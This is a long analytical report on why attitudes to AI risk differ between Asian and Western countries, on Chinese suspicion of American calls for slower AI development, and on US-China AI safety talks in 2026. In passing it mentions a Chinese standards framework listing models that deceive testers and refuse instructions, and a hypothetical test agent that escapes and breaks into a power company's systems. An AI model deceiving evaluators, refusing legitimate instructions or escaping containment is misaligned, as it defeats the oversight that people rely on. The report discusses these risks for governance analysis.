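A Gallup survey published five days after Pew's found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026), *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, in Semafor. Gallup's own summary, Diego-Rosell (2026), *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that worry remains high in Western countries. Pew and Gallup disagree about whether the world as a whole is more hopeful than worried, but both find plenty of worry in rich Western countries.

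The Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll covers more of Southeast Asia than the other surveys, but its data are from 2021, before ChatGPT. Interviewers asked some 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI, described as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Roupakia and colleagues report that 57% in East Asia expected it to help, compared with 48% in north-western Europe, 39% worldwide and 33% in Southeast Asia. East Asia therefore differed much more from Southeast Asia than from north-western Europe.

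Opinion also differed between Southeast Asian countries. About half of the respondents in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore expected AI to help. In Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, more people expected harm than help.

A fifth survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, asked about trust in AI. Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries* reports that the survey covered 48,340 people and that close to 65% of Singaporeans consider AI trustworthy, the highest share among the Asian countries surveyed. Worldwide, more than half of people are unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

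People can be enthusiastic about AI without always trusting it. Ipsos found that 79% of respondents in China use AI tools even though they don't always trust them, the highest share in the region.

The surveys partly support the claim that Asians worry less about AI. People in China, India and South Korea are clearly less worried than people in the United States and Australia, or at least more hopeful. The evidence is much weaker for Japan, and for Southeast Asia it depends on the year and the question.

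### Who answers the surveys

Ipsos interviews people mainly online and cautions that its online samples in many emerging economies are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. This matters because educated people tend to be more optimistic about AI. In the World Risk Poll, 53% of Southeast Asians with higher education expected AI to mostly help, compared with 26% of those with primary education.

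The effect on a national figure can be large. Suppose a country contained only these two groups, and 15% of its people had higher education. In a representative sample, about 30% would be optimistic. In an online sample of the same population in which 70% had higher education, about 45% would be optimistic.

The Melbourne and KPMG researchers matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and region, but samples matched this way can still contain too many graduates.

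In Indonesia, for example, more people expected AI to harm than to help in 2021, yet five years later Ipsos found 76% excited about AI products and services. Opinion has probably shifted since people began using chatbots, but we can't tell by how much from these two surveys. Ipsos reached a different mix of people, and the earlier survey asked about machines that make their own decisions, which sound more alarming than products and services.

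Pew's samples aim to represent whole populations, and its interviewers visit people at home in countries such as India and Indonesia. Its surveys there reach villagers whom an online panel would miss, as well as many people who know little about AI. In 2026 only 4% of adults in Bangladesh had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% in Singapore, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). Low concern in Bangladesh may therefore mean that people haven't thought about AI yet.

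In China, respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. No survey here measures how often that happens.

### Do they worry about different things?

South Koreans are among the least likely people in Pew's survey to be mainly concerned about AI, but around 70% or more expect it to reduce jobs over the next 20 years. They are also among the most likely to expect a wider gap between rich and poor. Ipsos found the same combination. In its survey, 14% of South Koreans thought AI would improve the job market, while 55% thought AI would worsen it.

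Fear that AI will reduce jobs follows a country's income more closely than whether it is in Asia or the West. Australians and Americans expect about as much job loss as South Koreans do. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55% of adults in 18 high-income countries expect fewer jobs, compared with 36% in 18 middle-income countries. Singapore is an exception among the high-income countries. In the middle-income group, 34% were not sure, so part of the difference again comes from people without an opinion.

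Ipsos found that people in China, India and Thailand were more hopeful about their own work than about other people's, which may help explain how fear of unemployment and enthusiasm for AI coexist.

People in Southeast Asia worry more about theft of their personal data than people in most of the world. In 2021, 43% of them were "very worried" about it when they used the internet or social media, about twice the global average of 21%. Latin America's figure was slightly higher, so the worry is not unique to Asia. It seems to affect opinions of AI. In Southeast Asia, 34% of those who were very worried expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those who were not worried.

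These figures are almost no help in judging how many people fear extinction. A Thai respondent who is nervous about AI could be thinking of voice-cloning scams, job losses or the end of humanity. Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam, about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026), but this result doesn't show which dangers of AI they had in mind.

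### What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers understand the technology better than the public, and the research project AI Impacts has run several surveys asking them directly about extreme outcomes. In its 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018), researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74.

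That difference is about timing. If it affected worry at all, it should have made the Asian researchers more worried, because they expected to have less time to prepare. The survey also grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, so it counted a Tsinghua University graduate working in California as Asian. The survey is too old to show what researchers expect now. The Chinese companies that Chan describes expect self-improving AI to take off later than Americans do, which is roughly the reverse of what the survey found.

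Zeng Yi and Kang Sun surveyed people in China for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong Artificial Intelligence*. Separating "can" from "should" was sensible, because someone who thinks strong AI is impossible has no reason to fear it. But a survey conducted only in China cannot show whether Chinese opinion differs from opinion elsewhere.

A newer survey seems to show that few researchers anywhere worry about extinction. University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, found that 3.4% were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

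Given the question's wording, a researcher who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone might still name fraud, because she sees it every week. So the 3.4% measures how many people had existential risk at the top of their minds, not how many take it seriously. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and remain under human control, came up in 4.0% of answers. Some answers belong to more than one category, so the two together make up at most 7.4%.

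AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked for probabilities instead. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This result looks very different from the other survey's, but the two are compatible because the other survey asked for respondents' main worry.

Karanam does not break the results down by country, so the 3.4% figure cannot support claims about Asian researchers or how they differ from Western ones.

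### The argument from religion and philosophy

The best-known cultural explanation concerns Japan. Joichi Ito, a Japanese technology investor who then directed the MIT Media Lab, set out a version of it in a 2018 article for *Wired*, *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*. Applied to East Asia as a whole, the argument runs like this:

1. Shinto, Buddhist and Confucian ideas draw a less sharp line between persons and things than Christianity does.
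2. People who grow up with these ideas therefore find intelligent machines less threatening.
3. Their governments therefore treat AI as less dangerous.

The first premise fits Shinto best. In Shinto, spirits called *kami* can live in mountains, trees and some man-made objects. Buddhism offers some support too. The roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed the "uncanny valley", argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have the potential for enlightenment. A Japanese temple has also held memorial services for Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

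Confucianism does not explain these attitudes well. Confucian thinkers define people largely by their relationships and duties, such as those between parent and child. A chatbot has no parents to honour or children to raise, so a Confucian could distinguish it sharply from a person. The same ideas could make someone more worried about AI. China's rules on AI companions forbid services that damage users' real relationships, and a Confucian would support that aim.

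The belief that objects can have spirits is a doubtful reason to expect less fear of AI, even in Japan, where Shinto originated. In Japanese folklore, old tools can acquire spirits and take revenge on owners who threw them away. Someone who believes a computer can have a will of its own has more reason to fear that it might be hostile than someone who sees it as a mere machine.

The last premise, about policy, has the least support. Japan changed its approach to regulating AI twice between 2024 and 2026, while its religious traditions stayed the same. China has inherited both Buddhist and Confucian ideas, yet it regulates AI much more strictly than Japan.

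Religion could still influence policy a little, for instance by making voters more willing to accept robots in care homes. But other causes, such as the shortage of care workers, would have the same effect and are easier to show.

### Testing the argument on robots

Long before chatbots became popular, researchers tested the idea that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots. *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (Bartneck and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 467 people in seven countries. Its 14 questions measured negative attitudes to interacting with robots, their influence on society and emotions in dealing with them. The researchers recruited about half the participants at universities and the rest through online communities for Aibo enthusiasts.

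Participants from the United States had the most positive attitude towards robots and those from Mexico the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. This counts against the cultural argument, which predicts that the Japanese should be more relaxed than the Americans. The samples were small, with an average of 67 people per country, and included students and robot enthusiasts, who are not typical citizens. The result is better evidence against a large Japanese preference for robots than for any exact ranking of countries.

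People may also hide their feelings in a questionnaire, or be unaware of them. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2009) tried to avoid this problem in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* by testing how readily staff at a Japanese and an American university associated robots or humans with pleasant things or with weapons. Both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons, although the Japanese staff had much more experience of robots. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that something other than attitudes probably explains why Japan uses so many robots. They listed history and religion among the possible explanations, along with economic structure and government policy, so they did not rule out culture.

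The best evidence that culture matters comes from *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024), which starts from two models of the self that psychologists use. In the independent model, a person is separate from her surroundings and acts on them. In the interdependent model, she is connected to her surroundings, which also act on her. The researchers expected people to apply the model common in their culture when they imagined their ideal AI.

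In two surveys, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it than European Americans did. They were also more likely to want AI that could influence them and its surroundings. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups, which shows that such differences also exist within a single country.

Ge and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. They measured what people want from AI, not how much they fear it, and someone who wants a close relationship with a machine may also be very afraid of losing it or of what it might become. Comparing Chinese and American respondents also cannot fully separate the effect of ideas about the self from the effects of other differences between the countries, such as recent economic growth.

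Chinese citizens may care less about controlling AI, but their government insists that AI always remain under human control. This is further evidence that official policy does not simply follow popular culture.

Public opinion across the region is another rough test of whether culture explains attitudes. Thailand and Cambodia are both overwhelmingly Buddhist and share the same branch of Buddhism, but in 2021, 49% of Thais expected AI to mostly help, while more Cambodians expected harm than help. Muslim-majority Indonesia and Malaysia were as pessimistic as Cambodia in 2021 but about as excited as Thailand in 2026. Religion therefore predicts opinion poorly within Southeast Asia, though it could still explain a smaller part of the differences.

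### Growth, trust, experience and the media

Economic hopes may explain more than culture does. In an earlier Ipsos survey of 30 countries, people tended to be most excited about AI where they most expected it to help the economy, as in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia (Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*). In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents in China and 65% in India expected AI to improve their economies, while more Australians expected it to hurt their economy than to help it.

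People who have seen wages rise as new technology arrived have good reason to expect that to continue. This would explain the contrast in attitudes between China, whose economy has grown enormously since the 1990s, and Japan, where real wages have barely risen in 30 years. A Buddhist or Confucian heritage cannot explain it, since the two countries share much of that heritage. But Poland is an exception to the growth explanation. It has also become far richer since the 1990s, yet concern about AI there rose by eight percentage points in a year. The survey results may also partly reflect the reverse effect, in which liking AI makes people more likely to believe that it will help the economy.

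Present income is a weaker explanation. A median of 40% of people in high-income countries are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31% in middle-income ones, but Pew found that income per person is much less closely related to concern than to expectations about jobs. South Korea, for example, is rich but enthusiastic about AI.

Trust in government also seems to matter. In the World Risk Poll, 39% of people who thought their government cared a lot about their wellbeing expected AI to mostly help, compared with 29% of those who thought it did not care at all. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while 22% of Greeks did. Greeks were also more than twice as likely as Indians to be mainly concerned about AI.

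This trust can't be based on much knowledge of the rules. About eight in ten people in Bangladesh trust their country to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), but hardly any of them have heard much about AI. They probably trust the authorities in general, including on AI. Trust also explains only part of the differences between regions, since the gap between trusting and distrusting people was ten percentage points, while the gap between East Asia and Southeast Asia was 24.

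Within countries, surveys suggest that people who know more about AI tend to be less afraid of it. In 2025, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). Between countries, the pattern largely disappears or reverses. Americans and Australians have heard far more about AI than Indians have, and they are far more worried.

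A likely reason is that people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be young and educated, and may be optimistic about technology for other reasons. Familiarity itself may have little effect. In the study by Bartneck and colleagues, previous experience with Aibo was associated with a better attitude to robots, but owning an Aibo did not improve it.

Young people in Japan are not reliably calm about AI either. Japan is one of the countries where concern rose among adults under 35 in the past year, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). Shinto may influence how they see machines, but it did not prevent this rise in concern.

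The last rival explanation is the media, since Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot from a 1950s comic, while Americans saw the Terminator. These examples are selective. Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, also drew a story in which computers that govern rival cities lead humanity into a nuclear war, and American films have plenty of lovable robots.

News coverage may have more influence than fiction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about existential risk can make AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe. In China, where the government controls the press and promotes AI, people may see fewer such headlines. Nobody has shown that this accounts for China's enthusiasm, and people in India, where newspapers can report what they like about AI, are almost as excited.

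Of these explanations, expected economic benefit fits the survey results best, followed by trust in government. No experiment has tested either, and countries such as China score high on both, so surveys like these cannot separate their effects.

### Is the cultural difference overstated?

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2020) argues that people overestimate how deeply East Asia and the West disagree about AI. Its authors, who work in Britain and China and include Zeng Yi, think misunderstandings create more distrust than fundamental differences in values do.

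Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues use China's social credit system as an example of how Westerners misunderstand China. Many Western reports described it as a single score that the state gives to every citizen, but it was a mix of local experiments, blacklists and financial records. A reader who believed those reports would conclude that Chinese people accept something Westerners would find intolerable. Few Western researchers read Chinese documents in the original, which adds to the misunderstanding. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also point out that people can agree on a practical rule for different reasons. For example, a Buddhist and a Kantian might both oppose an AI system that deceives its users.

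Official principles may be a poor guide to values, because governments in Beijing and Brussels can both endorse "fairness" or "safety" and mean different things. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, covers political stability as well as accidents. Governments can also express the same values in different words.

Ge and colleagues provide a better answer, because they found a measurable difference in what Chinese and American respondents want from AI, which shows that cultural difference is more than a misunderstanding. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues were questioning how much such differences matter for governance, not whether they exist. A preference for a friendlier or more independent machine does not settle whether it should be tested for weapons knowledge.

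The survey results are also compatible with shared values. Large majorities in China are excited about AI and large majorities in Australia are not, but people with the same values can disagree about whether a new technology will make them better off. A Chinese worker and an Australian worker may both want secure jobs, and differ about AI only because one expects it to create them.

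## Chinese suspicion of Western warnings, and the terms of cooperation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head the American AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, called for slower development of frontier AI. Chinese state newspapers accused them of trying to protect American dominance. Officials in Beijing agreed that people could lose control of AI, but wanted all countries to decide together what to do about it.

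### Accepting the risk but not the proposal

China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, called the appeals a "coordinated play" in an editorial on 14 September, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. It compared the three companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing who may join. A day earlier, the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, had described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China and keeping an American monopoly.

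The newspapers attacked the proposal and the people behind it, but in the passages Reuters quotes, neither denied that AI could escape human control. The Global Times even warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", which makes sense only if the risk is real.

The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun came closer to dismissing the danger on 14 September, when he criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the next day he called for prompt safeguards against AI getting out of control. He added that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions, ETV Bharat reported. On the same day as the China Daily editorial, TC260 had published version 3.0 of its framework, which includes the entries on models that deceive testers and refuse instructions.

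Beijing has accepted some delays in AI. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI. But those rules dealt largely with content, so the episode does not show that China would pause training a model because it might be dangerous.

### Do the warnings protect an American lead?

The editorials rest on an argument that runs roughly like this:

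1. The companies calling for a slower pace are ahead of their Chinese rivals.
2. A slowdown would fix that lead in place.
3. American export controls show that keeping China behind is the real aim.
4. The warnings are therefore a strategy.

The American companies are ahead, but estimates of their lead vary. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the Arena benchmark in March. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to skills such as hacking. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that the gap was a matter of months, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

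Whether a slowdown would preserve the American companies' lead depends on who slows down. Suppose that lead is eight months. The figures in the table are invented and measure progress in months of work at normal speed.

| What happens for one year | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Only American companies slow to half speed | 6 | 12 | 2 |
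| Both sides slow to half speed | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Both slow down, and chip controls slow China further | 6 | 3 | 11 |

An agreement among three American companies would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, so by itself it would shrink the American lead. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, as the White House alleged in a memorandum before the May summit. The editorials' fear is realistic only if a slowdown also binds Chinese companies, or if Washington tightens its export controls at the same time.

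There is good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead. Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance", and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy and overtake. Anthropic, which now wants a slower pace, has also given Beijing grounds for suspicion. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, it published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to come within a few months of American models.

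But the American government and American companies do not share one plan. In September Trump, whose administration runs the export controls, dismissed the warnings as a "global warming scam" and claimed that restricting AI would benefit China. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are an American scheme to hold China back. Support for export controls doesn't prove insincerity either, since someone who thinks a technology is dangerous may also want to keep it from a rival.

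Chinese developers have a more practical complaint about the controls. At the World AI Conference in July, several people argued that if Washington cared about safety it would make more computing power available, because laboratories that are short of it test their models less thoroughly. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, record this view, but also find that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules. Such a laboratory might use extra chips to train a bigger model instead of testing the one it has. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz says Chinese regulators have also limited the supply by stopping laboratories from buying Nvidia chips, because they fear dependence on the United States.

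Even if Western warnings about AI helped the United States keep its lead, they could still be true. A company that sells water filters has a reason to say the tap water is contaminated, but only a test of the water can show whether it is. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has no interest in an American lead, yet it lists many of the same faults in AI models.

Some of the people giving these warnings also have little to gain from them. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic when he said publicly that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Leaving the company does not make him right, and a dramatic warning can bring fame. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, is a weaker example because he still works there. The editorials' suspicion is hardest to apply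 to Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who work in Beijing and would gain nothing from American dominance.

China's warnings are open to the same suspicion. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, observes that Chinese decision-makers gave the safety of foundation models low priority while China's models lagged behind. Now that those models are near the frontier, showing concern about safety helps Beijing claim leadership and win foreign markets. If having a motive were enough to discredit a warning, TC260's warnings would be discredited too. Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask who would have to slow down, for how long, and who would check compliance, but the American companies' interests are no reason to ignore the danger.

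### Risk as a field of rivalry

Dong (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University, had made a more careful version of this argument a year earlier, also in China Daily. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong asks why a threat to human survival has not united governments, and answers that defining the risk has itself become a way to compete.

Dong argues that the damage from a nuclear weapon is easy to measure, but that nobody can convince everyone which danger from AI is the greatest. Each party can therefore promote the definition of the danger that suits it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics builds on its experience of regulating data. China describes AI safety as a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.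 Companies do the same when they choose safety benchmarks that favour their own methods.

This account is fairer than the editorials because it includes China. Dong also says that calling risk "constructed" does not mean denying reality, and that technical research and safeguards remain essential. But the description of the United States was already out of date by September 2025. The Trump administration had by then spent months mocking AI safety, as Gewirtz recalls, so American companies and researchers talked about existential risk more than their government did.

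Dong also exaggerates how open to interpretation the dangers are. Governments can measure some risks, even though they may disagree about which matters most. CAICT, for example, counted how often non-experts could get working attack code from Chinese models.

Dong proposes giving up on a single global framework and letting different systems of rules compete as "governance laboratories". This could work well for labels on deepfakes, where a country that chooses badly can copy a neighbour. It is much less suitable for engineered pathogens, which need at least a few common rules because people everywhere could die if one country's rules fail.

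### What Beijing offers instead

China wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. It also promotes open models, which Xi Jinping presented in his July speech as a way for every country to benefit. Besides the 5,000 training places, China offered to set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union, and to give 30 countries access to an AI-powered weather warning system (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, a phrase that fits American export controls.

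The most ambitious part is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. In late 2025 it was still a proposal with few details, according to AI Safety in China. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the reported founders, and notes that no major Western democracy joined. Kazakhstan had not joined the Bletchley or Seoul texts, so WAICO has brought in at least one government that those earlier summits did not.

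Singapore is not among the ten founders Graylin names, but his list is incomplete, so it does not show how Singapore answered China's invitation. Joining would give Singapore another place to meet Chinese officials, but might weaken its reputation as neutral ground for American and Chinese scientists.

Graylin describes WAICO's agenda as training, infrastructure, and access to data and computing power for developing countries. He mentions no power to inspect laboratories or stop a model's release, and was still waiting for WAICO's first substantive work programme. WAICO therefore addresses the risk that developing countries will be excluded from AI much more directly than the loss of control that the American executives were warning about.

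That agenda may suit its members. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva ten days before the Shanghai signing, received more than 1,500 submissions in advance. Most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, but governments prioritized building their own capacity.

Critics suspect that WAICO will also serve China's industry. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a way to push developing countries onto Chinese chips, models and software. She says China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies were not very successful, but she finds this offer more attractive than most because poorer countries can't afford the best American models. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts Beijing would respect the diversity it promises. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building on its own data and languages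 to depend less on Chinese models.

Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to set standards and make countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. But he notes that WAICO's programme closely matches a fund for AI skills and computing power that the UN secretary-general has proposed. He recommends that other countries join WAICO as observers and link the two, instead of boycotting it. This seems sensible, since a boycott would leave poor countries with fewer suppliers to meet the same needs. A larger weakness of Beijing's offer is its own draft export rule, which could restrict exports of the most capable Chinese models.

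### The US-China dialogue from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round followed once Trump returned to office.

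Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in the Trump administration because its hacking abilities made the danger immediate. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Bessent said he wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". The writers at Fudan University thought this revealed an American ambition to set global rules.

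The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November.

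Beijing calls these talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not limit the talks to superintelligence as scientists use the word. On 28 September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

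The US and China share concerns that include attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and AI agents that get out of control, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

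Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Until one of them does, the agreement is a statement of principle that either side could interpret as it likes.

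The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). That report appeared before the meeting, so it does not cover the outcome.

### What stands in the way

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might take it for sabotage. A quick call could prevent a crisis, but only if the American company had noticed the escape and told Washington, and Beijing believed the explanation.

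The September agreement leaves much of this open. One investor asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. Public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up.

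Graylin suggests learning from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies concluded in 1972 although they expected to remain adversaries. For AI, the American and Chinese governments could agree on a list of incident types, a format for reports and a threshold for raising the alarm. This would require little trust and no shared laws. However, investigators may need days to find out who launched an AI agent, whereas a naval captain can usually see whose ship is approaching.

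The dispute over chips is harder to resolve. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Because the dialogue takes place within the trade talks, a quarrel over chips or tariffs could interrupt it. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

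The connection with trade could also make possible a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. But the United States could not take back the chips, and it might never know whether China had kept its promises.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opposes concessions. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. China's conduct in Geneva partly supports his prediction, but his approach would also confirm the Global Times's suspicion that Washington uses safety talks and chip controls for the same purpose. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* replies to such critics that China has paid more attention to AI's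 dangers since 2024. People Graylin met in China were willing to cooperate, but they in turn doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out the UN-led system that Beijing wants.

Experts disagree about which risks would make the best starting point for cooperation. Graylin thinks shared defence against criminals and terrorists is more promising than work on loss of control, which he says Chinese regulators do not focus on. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has found Chinese experts sceptical that terrorists will use AI to make weapons, perhaps because Beijing fears the United States more than foreign terrorists. Gewirtz rejects that explanation. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were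 about keeping AI under human control, which is slight evidence against Graylin's view, though they were too general to commit China to anything.

Sheehan does not expect much from any grand bargain and would start with technical talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities. Both countries would benefit, because a Chinese model that criminals can misuse also endangers Americans. Someone who learns how to test for an ability may also learn how to build it, so Sheehan would share only fairly general information. Testing is probably the most useful topic for now, since each government can test its own models better without trusting the other's promises.

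### India, Japan and South Korea between the two

India, Japan and South Korea are not parties to this dialogue, and the evidence of where they stand is indirect. Graylin names none of them among WAICO's founders. In July he was still waiting to see whether any member of the OECD, which includes Japan and South Korea, would seek even observer status.

Japan and South Korea are American allies and have mostly worked on frontier risk with Western governments. Both backed the Seoul leaders' declaration, which China did not sign, and Japan launched the Hiroshima Process with the G7. Japan is also seeking early access to the newest models, which gives it a reason to stay close to American developers. India keeps more distance from both the United States and China. The declaration it negotiated in New Delhi was mild enough for both to endorse. As a member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies,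 India could use one of China's proposed cooperation centres without joining WAICO.

All three countries have reasons to avoid relying entirely on either the United States or China. Washington's June order on Anthropic's models made no exception for allies, and China's draft export rule could limit the supply of Chinese models. Graylin adds that all three share American and European concerns about China's aggressive export practices. A slowdown agreed only between Washington and Beijing could leave them with older models and no say in when it ends.
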